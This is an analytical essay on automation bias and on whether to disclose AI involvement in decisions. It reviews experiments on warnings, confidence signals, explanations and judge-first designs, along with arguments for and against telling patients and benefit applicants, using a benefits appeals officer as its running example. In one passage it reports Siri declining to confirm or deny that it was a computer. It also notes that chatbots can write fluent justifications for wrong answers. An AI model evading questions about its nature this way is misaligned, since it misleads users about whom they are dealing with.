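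Telling people that a tool has low accuracy may have little effect. In another version of their experiment, Engel and Grgić-Hlača also told participants that the machine's predictions had low accuracy, and the results were essentially the same as with the warnings alone. One possible reason is that the participants had no better basis for judging. People also find it hard to predict whether a stranger will reoffend, and learning that a tool is poor does not improve their own guesses. To act sensibly on an accuracy figure, people need to know how it compares with their own accuracy, and few officers or judges have ever seen a figure for their own.

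The figure must also describe the cases at hand. A model's score on medical exam questions is a poor guide to how it will do with a confused patient who leaves out important details, and the results of a national validation study may not hold in Wisconsin. An average can also hide differences between types of case. Suppose the appeals system is right 98 percent of the time about missed deadlines but only 60 percent of the time about good cause for leaving a job. If most appeals concern deadlines, the overall figure will look excellent and will mislead the officer about the good-cause appeals, where he should be most careful. Separate figures for each type of appeal would show him which ones need most of his time.

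### Uncertainty about the case at hand

Even separate figures don't distinguish between appeals of the same type. A system can also indicate how uncertain it is about each recommendation. This changes p from case to case, so an officer can spend limited time on the files that need it.

Suppose again that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and that the officer has ten minutes per appeal, or 1,000 minutes in all. The system marks 25 recommendations as uncertain, including 15 of the 20 that are wrong. If he accepts the other 75 unread, he can give each of the 25 the full 40 minutes. If he then corrects all 15 errors, he decides 95 appeals correctly. But if the marks were unrelated to the errors, the 25 files would contain only about five errors, and correcting them all would leave him with about 85 correct decisions.

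The benefit therefore depends on whether the system reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. A chatbot's phrase "I am fairly confident" may not track its accuracy. Even with reliable confidence marks, five applicants in the example lose out because the system was wrong about them but reported high confidence, which gave the officer a reason not to check.

The best evidence for this approach comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. It resembled the trial in Pakistan, with six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for every case, a coloured traffic light with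 a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so its result cannot be attributed to either one alone. The light is more likely to be the cause, because the figure was the same for all six cases and could not have pointed to the three bad ones. But the figure may have made physicians take the lights more seriously. The interval is also wide, and an improvement of one or two points would matter much less than one of 13.

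The errors may also have been easier for the lights to flag than they would be in a hospital, because the researchers had planted them and the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a rare disease hardly appears in its training data, other models may well have the same gap. They would then all agree on the wrong diagnosis, and the physician would see a green light.

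How a system presents its uncertainty also matters. One unsuccessful intervention in Bo and colleagues' experiment highlighted uncertain parts of the model's answer. Readers who see a highlighted phrase know that something may be wrong nearby, but they have to work out what it is. A red light on one case in six is easier to act on, because the physician can set the recommendation aside and diagnose the patient as usual.

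### Explanations

Explanations seem more promising because they give the decision-maker reasons to test. They can make the check quicker, which lowers C, or make an error easier to see, which raises d, but they don't show how likely the recommendation is to be wrong.

Explaining an AI's predictions often fails to stop people from relying on them too much. In a review, Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model. The predictions made their diagnoses less accurate, and adding standard explanations did not prevent this. The review also cites experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. People tended to use shortcuts instead of working through the reasons, much as people at a library photocopier let someone go first who gave an empty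 reason.

The same review cites 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking less burdensome than blind acceptance. Blind acceptance takes no effort, but it carries the risk of a mistake. In the earlier example, a check was worth 8 minutes of the officer's time. An explanation that shortens the check from 40 minutes to 20 leaves him with the same reason to sign without reading. One that shortens it to five makes checking the better choice, even if he thinks only of his own workload.

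Solving a large maze can take several minutes, but checking a route that someone has drawn takes seconds, because any line that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. Some decisions at work are also easier to check than to make. If the system finds that an applicant resigned on 3 March and links to the resignation letter, the officer can quickly confirm the date. But a list of the factors that most influenced a risk score may accurately describe the software's calculation without giving him any way to tell whether the answer is right.

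Language models can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that such confident prose could make automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it reviewed had not directly tested this. An explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. Readers can catch an error when a citation points to a missing page, but they usually can't detect one from how well a paragraph is written.

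Experiments on explanations also have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, the model's output was 5 percentage points more accurate when it was prompted to reason step by step than with a default prompt. Doctors who read step-by-step explanations could therefore do better because they received better diagnoses, and the researchers ran further checks to account for this. The paper also cites earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. If that holds for explanations, it complicates proposals to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's.

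In the benefits appeal, even an excellent explanation might not reveal that the system had missed the employer's email. If every sentence of its analysis linked to a page in the file, the officer could quickly confirm each one and find nothing wrong, because the analysis doesn't mention the email. A list of the documents the system had not used would help him more. He could read it in a minute, see "email from employer" and know where to look.

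No such list exists for whether caring for a dying friend is good cause to leave a job. The officer can check that the friend was ill and that the applicant looked after him, but he can't look up whether that is reason enough. He has to think the question through himself, which takes as long with the system's explanation as without it, and the explanation may persuade him before he starts.

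## The case for disclosure as a necessary baseline, and its critics

A label does little for the benefits officer, who already knows about the AI system. The applicant may not know, and people who call disclosure necessary usually have someone like her in mind. They don't have to claim that disclosure improves anyone's decisions. Krügel and colleagues, who deny that transparency is enough, still want people to know whenever they are dealing with a bot. Gallegos and colleagues, whose labels left persuasion unchanged, note that labels may also slow the spread of AI-generated material or help people choose what to read. They tested neither effect, but they conclude that reducing persuasion should not be the main reason for a labelling policy.

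### A red flag for machines

Calls for disclosure predate today's chatbots. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a law under which designers should not build autonomous systems that people are likely to mistake for anything else, and the systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name refers to Alan Turing, whose test is whether a machine can pass for a human, and to the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh conceded that the Act restricted cars more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he defended its underlying idea that the public has a right to a warning while it adjusts to a new technology.

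Walsh worried that a machine might impersonate someone we trust, that people might have accidents because they expected human abilities from it, or that they might become attached to it. When he asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. Walsh thought this a dangerous precedent, though hardly any adult would have been fooled. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) took up his proposal in its response to Scotland's AI strategy.

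Walsh's rule is about direct encounters, so it would cover a chatbot on the benefits agency's website but not the appeals tool, which interacts only with the officer. He also thought society might repeal such a law once AI became normal. A permanent duty to tell the applicant about the tool therefore needs further arguments.

### Concealment as deception

One argument for disclosure is that hiding an AI's involvement wrongs people even when it does no other harm. It depends on the assumptions that concealment leaves people with a false belief about who dealt with them, and that knowingly leaving them with that belief is wrong in itself. For example, a man who receives a condolence letter from an old friend and later learns that a chatbot wrote it has a complaint, even though the letter comforted him.

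The main objection is that silence about AI deceives only people who would assume something false without disclosure. A patient who assumes nothing about how her doctor reads a scan is not misled if he uses AI without telling her. In focus groups and interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to be told so that he would know AI had also influenced the doctor's opinion.

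People's assumptions also vary. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 percent of the readers who saw no label wrongly thought a person had written the AI-generated message, while the others thought an AI had or were unsure. The share who make this mistake will probably shrink as people get used to AI.

The deception argument is therefore strongest against impersonation and false answers. Medical Economics (2025) reports that US informed consent law may require doctors to disclose AI use when a patient asks directly, although the law professor Sara Gerke says it does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Whether anyone has to volunteer that AI is involved depends more on what the other person could do with the information.

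### Contesting and refusing

People cannot contest or refuse a use of AI that they do not know about. This is close to a truism, so this argument for disclosure depends on its other premise, that people have a right to contest or refuse the use of AI.

The more practical argument for disclosure is that it helps people contest decisions. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that a patient who knows that AI contributed to her scan is better able to ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody would otherwise notice. One can object that she could question any finding, whether or not AI was involved, just as the benefits applicant could win with her employer's email without knowing about the AI. But knowing about the system helps people work out what to question. An applicant who believes that an officer read her whole file has little reason to ask which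 documents he saw.

A right to refuse AI is harder to defend. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) based one on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the worry that a few companies will monopolise AI diagnosis. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, replies that the same argument would give patients a right to refuse managed care, the American system in which insurers limit treatment to control costs. Patients have long had rational concerns about managed care, but they have no such right. Refusal also becomes more expensive as machine learning is built into X-ray and ECG machines, because a hospital would have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who object.

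His reply allows for refusal where an alternative is easy to provide. Walsh imagined a recorded message that let callers press 1 to reach a person. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* asks doctors to respect a patient's refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. In Nevada, where the appeals tool can be used without claimants' consent, disclosure mainly helps them contest the result.

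### Outside scrutiny and other safeguards

Auditors and journalists can look for faults that affect many cases only if they know where agencies use AI. The obvious objection is that this is a reason to keep records, not to notify each person. An agency could list its systems in a public register and give auditors its logs without mentioning AI in its letters to individuals.

However, outsiders often depend on complaints, and people can't complain about AI use they don't know about. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, one participant wanted to be told about AI in device monitoring so they would know whom to contact if something went wrong. A register helps that patient only if it also shows whether the AI played a part in their own care.

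The last argument for disclosure as a baseline is that other safeguards depend on it. Krügel's team recommends teaching people the limits of AI, for example by having them ask a chatbot for alternative arguments. Only someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot can apply that lesson. Similarly, patients are unlikely to ask for a human to review an automated finding if they think a human made it.

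Hatherley's preferred safeguards do not require the patient to know that AI is involved. They include audits for bias, monitoring after a system goes into use, and "silent" tests, in which a hospital runs a system on real cases before anyone acts on its output. A traffic light that flags doubtful recommendations requires the officer to know about the AI, but not the applicant. So the argument supports only the conclusion that whoever operates a safeguard needs to know AI is involved, which is narrower than what its defenders want.

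### Hatherley's case against telling patients

Hatherley asks whether it is wrong for clinicians not to tell patients that they use machine learning. He doesn't ask whether telling them would be better even if it isn't required. He considers only systems that advise clinicians and don't keep learning once in use. He examines four possible grounds for a duty to disclose: the patient's right to refuse, the system's risks, the importance of the information to the patient's decision, and the patient's autonomy.

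On risk, he argues that telling a patient about an unreliable system does not make it safe. If a system performs badly in a new hospital or for some ethnic groups, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or stop using it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, agree that a patient's consent cannot excuse a faulty tool. But they still support disclosure when the choice depends on the patient's values, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking therapy. A sepsis alert built into the hospital's records is different because usually neither the patient nor the clinician can opt out of it.

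Hatherley also finds it inconsistent to demand warnings about biased algorithms when doctors don't warn patients about their own biases. He adds that expert users tend to reject algorithmic advice, so biased software may do less harm than a biased doctor. The experiments with planted errors weaken this second argument, since even trained physicians and experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

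The second ground is materiality. In the law of informed consent, information is material if a reasonable patient would consider it significant for her decision. Jessica Findley and co-authors (2020) argued that AI involvement is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley gives four answers:

- Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, as the legal scholar Glenn Cohen observed, and nobody expects them to disclose all that.
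- Patients' preferences alone cannot create a duty. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but he would not have to tell them that he is gay.
- People have shown an aversion to algorithms, but not to the doctors who use them.
- An aversion to algorithms is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not have it.

The example of the gay doctor shows that some preferences create no duty to disclose, but wanting to know how a doctor reached a diagnosis is different from wanting to know about his private life. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that in recent surveys, 60 percent of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63 percent said it was very true that they would want to be notified. These figures do not prove that a doctor who uses AI without telling patients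 has wronged anyone. They may still be enough to justify a law requiring disclosure, because voters in a democracy can require hospitals to tell them things without first proving that every hospital that doesn't is behaving badly.

The third answer is now much weaker. Schilke and Reimann found that people trust someone less when that person admits to using AI. But they measured trust, not consent to treatment, and a patient who trusts her doctor a little less might still have the operation.

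The fourth answer works only if the algorithm is better than the alternative. A patient who hesitates over an unvalidated tool is being careful, not irrational. Cohen himself thinks the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor lacks good grounds for believing the AI's recommendation.

The third ground, autonomy, concerns values built into software. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, prioritized length of life over quality of life, though some patients would choose the reverse. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain such values too. He considers the threat to autonomy negligible as long as the clinician knows the system's priorities and discusses the options with the patient. He adds that if a doctor can explain a diagnosis only by pointing to the AI, telling the patient about the AI still gives her no reason for the diagnosis.

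Much of his case depends on hospitals and clinicians doing their jobs properly, in which case a patient loses little by not knowing about the software. When they don't, a notice might be her only clue, but it would be a weak one, because she would learn from it that the doctor used a tool, not that he used it badly.

The argument is also harder to apply outside medicine. A patient can turn down her doctor's advice, whatever its source, but the benefits applicant has no such choice about a ruling. The officer exercises public power over her and owes her reasons for his decision. She has more need than a patient to be able to check whether those reasons came from someone who had read her file.

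### Three hard cases

A rule requiring agencies to disclose every use of AI would cover the spelling checker in an officer's word processor. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests that a hospital need not tell each patient about routine grammar editing of text that a clinician has approved, as long as it is open about the practice in general. A notice could also mislead an applicant if she assumed that AI had done all the work, as readers of headlines with AI labels do. But a tool that changes "she may have resigned" to "she resigned" has altered a finding of fact, even if the agency bought it to correct grammar.

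A second case is a triage score that doesn't change the decision. Suppose a hospital's software rates how urgently each new arrival needs care, and the nurse would have put a particular patient in the same place in the queue without it. If the score made no difference, there seems to be nothing to tell the patient, but the nurse may not know whether it did. In the trolley experiment, people were poor at identifying whether advice had changed their own judgment. A workable rule would have to depend on whether the nurse saw the score before deciding and whether it could have made a difference. Under that rule, the hospital would not have to disclose scores from a silent trial, where staff don't see them, as part of the decision, although it may have to tell patients that it is using their data.

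Even a tool that changes no decisions matters to the public. Taxpayers, for instance, have an interest in learning that Pennsylvania's risk assessment tool apparently had no effect on sentences.

Finally, the presence of some systems is obvious. In the cardiovascular study, two-thirds of those surveyed (28 people) thought it important to be told about every use of AI in their care. In the focus groups, however, some were content not to hear about minor uses, and one thought it obvious that AI handled appointment scheduling. Survey answers about "every use" may therefore overstate how much people want to be told.

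What is obvious to an adult may not be obvious to everyone. Walsh's five-year-old daughter had a doll that answered questions through Siri, and he doubted she realised that a smartphone was producing the answers. People also mistake human work for AI. Walsh was once explaining to a friend how a self-service checkout might recognise fruit by its colour and shape when the friend pointed to a screen behind him that showed a human operator doing it. Even people who recognise a chatbot cannot tell from it what else the agency does with AI. An applicant who uses one to file her appeal, for example, would not know whether another system will recommend the outcome.

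### The penalty for honesty

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less. The research comprised 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people see work as less legitimate once they learn that AI had a part in it. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust, nor did making disclosure mandatory or telling people about the AI beforehand. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

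This gives people a reason to hide their AI use. The two researchers warn, in an article also published by the University of Arizona, that trust suffers even more if someone else exposes the AI use later. But people who stay silent may never be exposed, while those who disclose are certain to lose some trust. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, someone who cares only about reputation will stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. For an email or a report, the chance is probably far lower than that.

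Defenders of disclosure can use this to argue that it should be mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, honest people lose out to those who keep quiet. An enforced rule makes people who hide their use of AI more likely to be exposed, and it holds competitors to the same duty. It would not restore the lost trust, since people also lost trust when disclosure was mandatory. But some of that trust may have depended on a false belief that a person had done all the work, and it is not unfair to lose trust gained that way. It is unfair when people mark down work done with AI that is just as good.

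The penalty may also be small in some settings. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, disclosure did not greatly reduce patients' satisfaction with the messages. Patients preferred the shortest notice, "This message was written by Dr T. with the support of automated tools", which still names the doctor as the author. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI in news writing, found that only some disclosures led to a dilemma between transparency and trust. Satisfaction with a message differs from trust in its sender, so these results do not contradict the 13 experiments.

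### Advisers who feel free to exaggerate

Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. The classic evidence, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), concerns human advisers with a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation describes an experiment with 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for estimating its value accurately. The others advised them after examining the jar closely, and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's answer was accurate, and others if it was too high.

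| What advisers earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates (hidden) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. When advisers had to disclose their conflict of interest, they recommended estimates $4 higher than when it stayed hidden. The students who received this advice discounted it somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate was close to the true value only because students tended to guess too low and the inflated advice pulled the average up. Individual estimates were further off. The dissertation describes this tendency as a weakness of the study and reports a second one, in which participants estimated house prices with much better information.

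Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person has been warned, and may also exaggerate because they expect that person to discount their advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, write that people who learn of a conflict trust the advice less but may feel pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation.

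The best reply comes from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014). Sah and Loewenstein first reproduced the finding that disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers who knew the number of filled dots in a grid overstated it by an average of 92 when they had to disclose their conflict of interest, and by 29 when they did not. Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the pay that rewarded high estimates. When they had to disclose their choice, only 33 percent did, and the share of recipients who got the number nearly right rose from 14 to 35 percent. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, fewer advisers again accepted the conflict when they had to disclose it.

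Cain and Banker doubt several other experiments that favour disclosure, because these made it unrealistically clear that an adviser was lying. Doctors with a conflict of interest usually believe their own advice. As in those experiments, the advisers in *Nothing to Declare* knew the right answer, so their bias was deliberate. But disclosure helped there mainly because fewer advisers accepted pay that gave them a conflict. Doctors could respond in the same way, since they can decline a drug company's money without first admitting that it would bias them.

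None of these experiments involved AI. They studied conflicts of interest, which are closer to the hidden purpose of a sales chatbot than to the mere fact that an adviser is a machine. Because software has no conscience, a warning could only ease the consciences of the people who deploy it. A campaign that has to display a warning could instruct its chatbot to push harder, and the benefits officer might read a file less carefully because the applicant has been notified. Both examples are guesses based on research on human advisers.

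The 2014 result suggests that the timing of disclosure matters. An agency that has to publish its plans before it buys a system can still choose a better one or none at all. Once it has signed a long contract, it is more like an adviser who cannot avoid a conflict of interest. Competition may also help. Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but the applicant cannot take her appeal to another agency.

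### Shifting the responsibility

Hatherley worries mainly that hospitals and developers would use a duty to disclose to avoid blame, claiming to have done their part once they had told the patient about the system. Spector-Bagdady and London describe how this already happens with consent forms, which have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them. Patients often get the forms when they arrive at a clinic and must sign them to receive care there. Cain and Banker raise a similar danger, which they consider perhaps the most consequential of all, that relying on disclosure of conflicts of interest will replace efforts to reduce them.

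Defenders of disclosure can reply that giving information is different from asking permission. An agency can tell an applicant about the AI without asking her to accept its mistakes, and the agency's duty to test the system and check its output need not change. In line with this, Spector-Bagdady and London propose that a hospital first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then consider which uses call for the patient's consent. Even so, an agency's lawyer could argue that the applicant knew about the system and did not object, and a disclosure rule that allows this argument invites the abuse that Hatherley describes.

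### When does AI involvement matter enough?

Defenders of the baseline can answer most of these objections, but only if they drop the demand to disclose every use of AI. According to the Greenwall Foundation's summary of their work, the health law scholar Michelle Mello and her colleagues warn that telling patients about every tool is impractical and may overwhelm them or erode their trust. Physicians in focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* also worried about overloading patients. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use. The baseline view therefore needs a threshold for when to disclose, and each candidate has a weakness.

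| Disclose when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Anyone uses AI at all | Spelling checkers count, and important notices get lost among trivial ones |
| A reasonable person would want to know | The answer shifts with public attitudes and is hard to predict |
| AI changed the outcome | Decision-makers often cannot tell |
| AI output could have changed the outcome | Someone has to judge what each tool could do |

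The last of these handles the hard cases best. It excludes a spelling checker that corrects only spelling, includes the score that the nurse saw, and does not depend on anyone's memory of what influenced them. It still needs to account for the stakes, because a system that picks appointment times can also change an outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* combines several tests. It recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences diagnosis, treatment or counselling, when they deal directly with a chatbot, or when the technology adds uncertainties that a reasonable patient would care about. The review of surgical decisions adds two further considerations, whether anyone has validated the system and whether an option without AI exists. Neither explains how to weigh these factors, so two careful hospitals could reach different answers about the same tool. Legislators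 have also set thresholds for disclosure.

An agency that applies the threshold to its own systems has a reason to classify them as minor if it expects to lose trust by disclosing. It could publish a list of the tools it considers too minor for individual notice, with its reasons, so that outsiders can dispute its classifications. Bioethics Today's *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* similarly suggests that scheduling, reminders and buying supplies may call for different kinds of transparency than clinical uses do.

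If the appeals system only summarised files, the agency could easily call that clerical work and leave it out of the letter. But if the summary omitted the employer's email and the officer read nothing else, he would refuse the claim as surely as if the system had recommended refusal.

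## Safeguards that change how people take AI advice

Telling the applicant that AI is involved doesn't change how the officer works. The agency could change that by requiring him to form a view before he sees the recommendation, by training him, or by redesigning the system so that it no longer recommends a decision. Disclosure often fails to make people careful or to show them which advice to doubt, and these safeguards are meant to do both.

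### Judging first

Medicine and aviation have long used cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", to make people think at the moment of decision instead of acting out of habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with AI advice. Their 199 American participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

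Normally the officer reads the AI's recommendation first and then decides whether checking the file is worth 40 minutes. Requiring him to make his own judgment first changes that calculation, because when the recommendation appears he has already done part of the work and has his own answer to compare with it.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
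|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but participants still did much worse on the misleading meals than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, which included picking the best substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which was not a significant difference. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a simple delay.

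Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those should have raised the total by almost five points. A rough calculation suggests that forcing also lowered accuracy by about five points on the meals where the AI was right. If the same trade-off held for an appeals system that is right nine times in ten, forcing would prevent about two wrong decisions in every hundred and cause four or five. Estimates from meal photographs are a poor guide to the size of either effect in a benefits office, but they show why a fall in over-reliance is not enough to recommend a safeguard.

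Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more. Their share of fully correct decisions on misleading meals rose from 2 to 11 percent, while the others' share rose from 3 to 6 percent, an increase that was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient.

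Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric violence risk. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

### What judging first costs when the advice is good

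*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each diagnostic case. The other group first wrote an assessment using ordinary references, then gave it to the system, which produced its own diagnosis and compared it with the physician's assessment.

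The physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who judged first scored 82 percent, but the 3-point difference could be chance (95 percent interval from −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16). Judging first need not be slow or unpopular. It added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven, or a minute and a half excluding six physicians who had not followed the procedure, and almost everyone in both groups enjoyed using the tool.

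The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so following it was a good strategy. The trial indicates a possible downside of judging first when the advice is sound, but it does not test whether judging first protects anyone when the advice is wrong.

People probably reject some good AI advice because they defend a view they have already formed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time, partly because they rejected most advice that contradicted them.

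Berger and colleagues propose not showing people the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations that recombined the existing judgments, this was 4.5 points more accurate than giving people advice. The gain came from cases in which the AI was right; when the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The method also needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, which would add a lot of work for an agency with a backlog.

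### When there isn't enough time

Working without AI first may help only people who have enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people conflicting documents about a polluted town and asked them to reach a decision and justify it in an essay. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

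| GPT-4o available | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays, significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal was statistically significant, although the separate comparisons of essay scores at 30 minutes were not. Given enough time, people with late access also wrote less one-sided essays than those without a chatbot, with about as many arguments.

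The chatbot worked only from the supplied documents, and the researchers found no case in testing where it misrepresented them. The experiment therefore measured how well people reasoned, not whether they caught mistakes. Its results are still a reason not to require a first judgment from officers without reducing their caseload. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied between the groups, so an agency could not rely on its officers' own assessments to find out whether the new procedure had helped.

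### Prompts to check, and reasons to bother

A lighter form of friction is to have people examine the advice before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people complete writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would change if one of its steps were different, and some answered both sets. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both sets may have been useless or even harmful. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so an agency that chose between the two by user preference would probably have picked the less effective one.

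A prompt aimed at a particular assumption gives people something to look for, unlike a standing reminder to be careful. Making the advice less convenient to use, without pointing to a specific concern, may only reduce reliance in general. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) draws this lesson from the experiment by Bo and colleagues, and adds that participants in some conditions became more confident after relying on the advice badly.

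People also need a reason to put effort into being right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy led participants to ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, though they still rarely admitted that they didn't know. This supports letting people request advice instead of showing it automatically, provided that they gain something by being right. An agency that judges its officers only by the number of appeals they close encourages them to request the advice.

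The benefits officer is well placed to judge first because he has just held a hearing. He could record a provisional ruling and his main reason before opening the system's recommendation. Suppose he would get 70 of 100 appeals right alone, the system gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 38 appeals, including 14 of the system's 20 errors. If the applicant had told him about her employer's email, a recommendation to refuse would conflict with his note and lead him to check the file again.

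But spending 40 minutes on each of the 38 files would take 25 hours, and he has less than 17 for all hundred files. The agency would have to give him more time or limit the procedure to a few kinds of appeal. Appeals about good cause are the obvious choice, since they depend most on his own judgment and he is unlikely to learn much from judging a missed deadline twice.

### Two kinds of literacy

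Krügel and colleagues wrote that the best remedy they could think of was to improve people's digital literacy, meaning their understanding of AI's limits. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, they proposed improving ethical literacy as well. They argued that many people lack a solid ethical stance, and that people with firm convictions will not so easily let a chatbot decide for them.

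Digital literacy and ethical literacy protect against different failures. An officer with digital literacy knows that a fluent analysis can omit a document, so being told that AI was involved gives him a reason to check the file. That knowledge is much less useful when he has to decide whether caring for a dying friend is good cause for leaving a job, because the system may have every fact right. If he also had ethical literacy, he would already have thought about what people owe their friends and why the good-cause rule exists, and he could weigh the recommendation against that thinking.

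The case for ethical literacy is an inference from the trolley experiments, which did not train anyone in it. Its weak point is that firm convictions may stop people from following bad advice but can also stop them from listening to a good objection. An officer who is certain that only illness in the family counts as good cause will resist the system's advice and still treat the applicant unfairly. Ethical literacy is worth teaching only if it means being able to give and revise reasons. An agency's own course might instead teach officers the agency's preferred answer, which would make rulings more uniform but would not make them the officers' own judgments.

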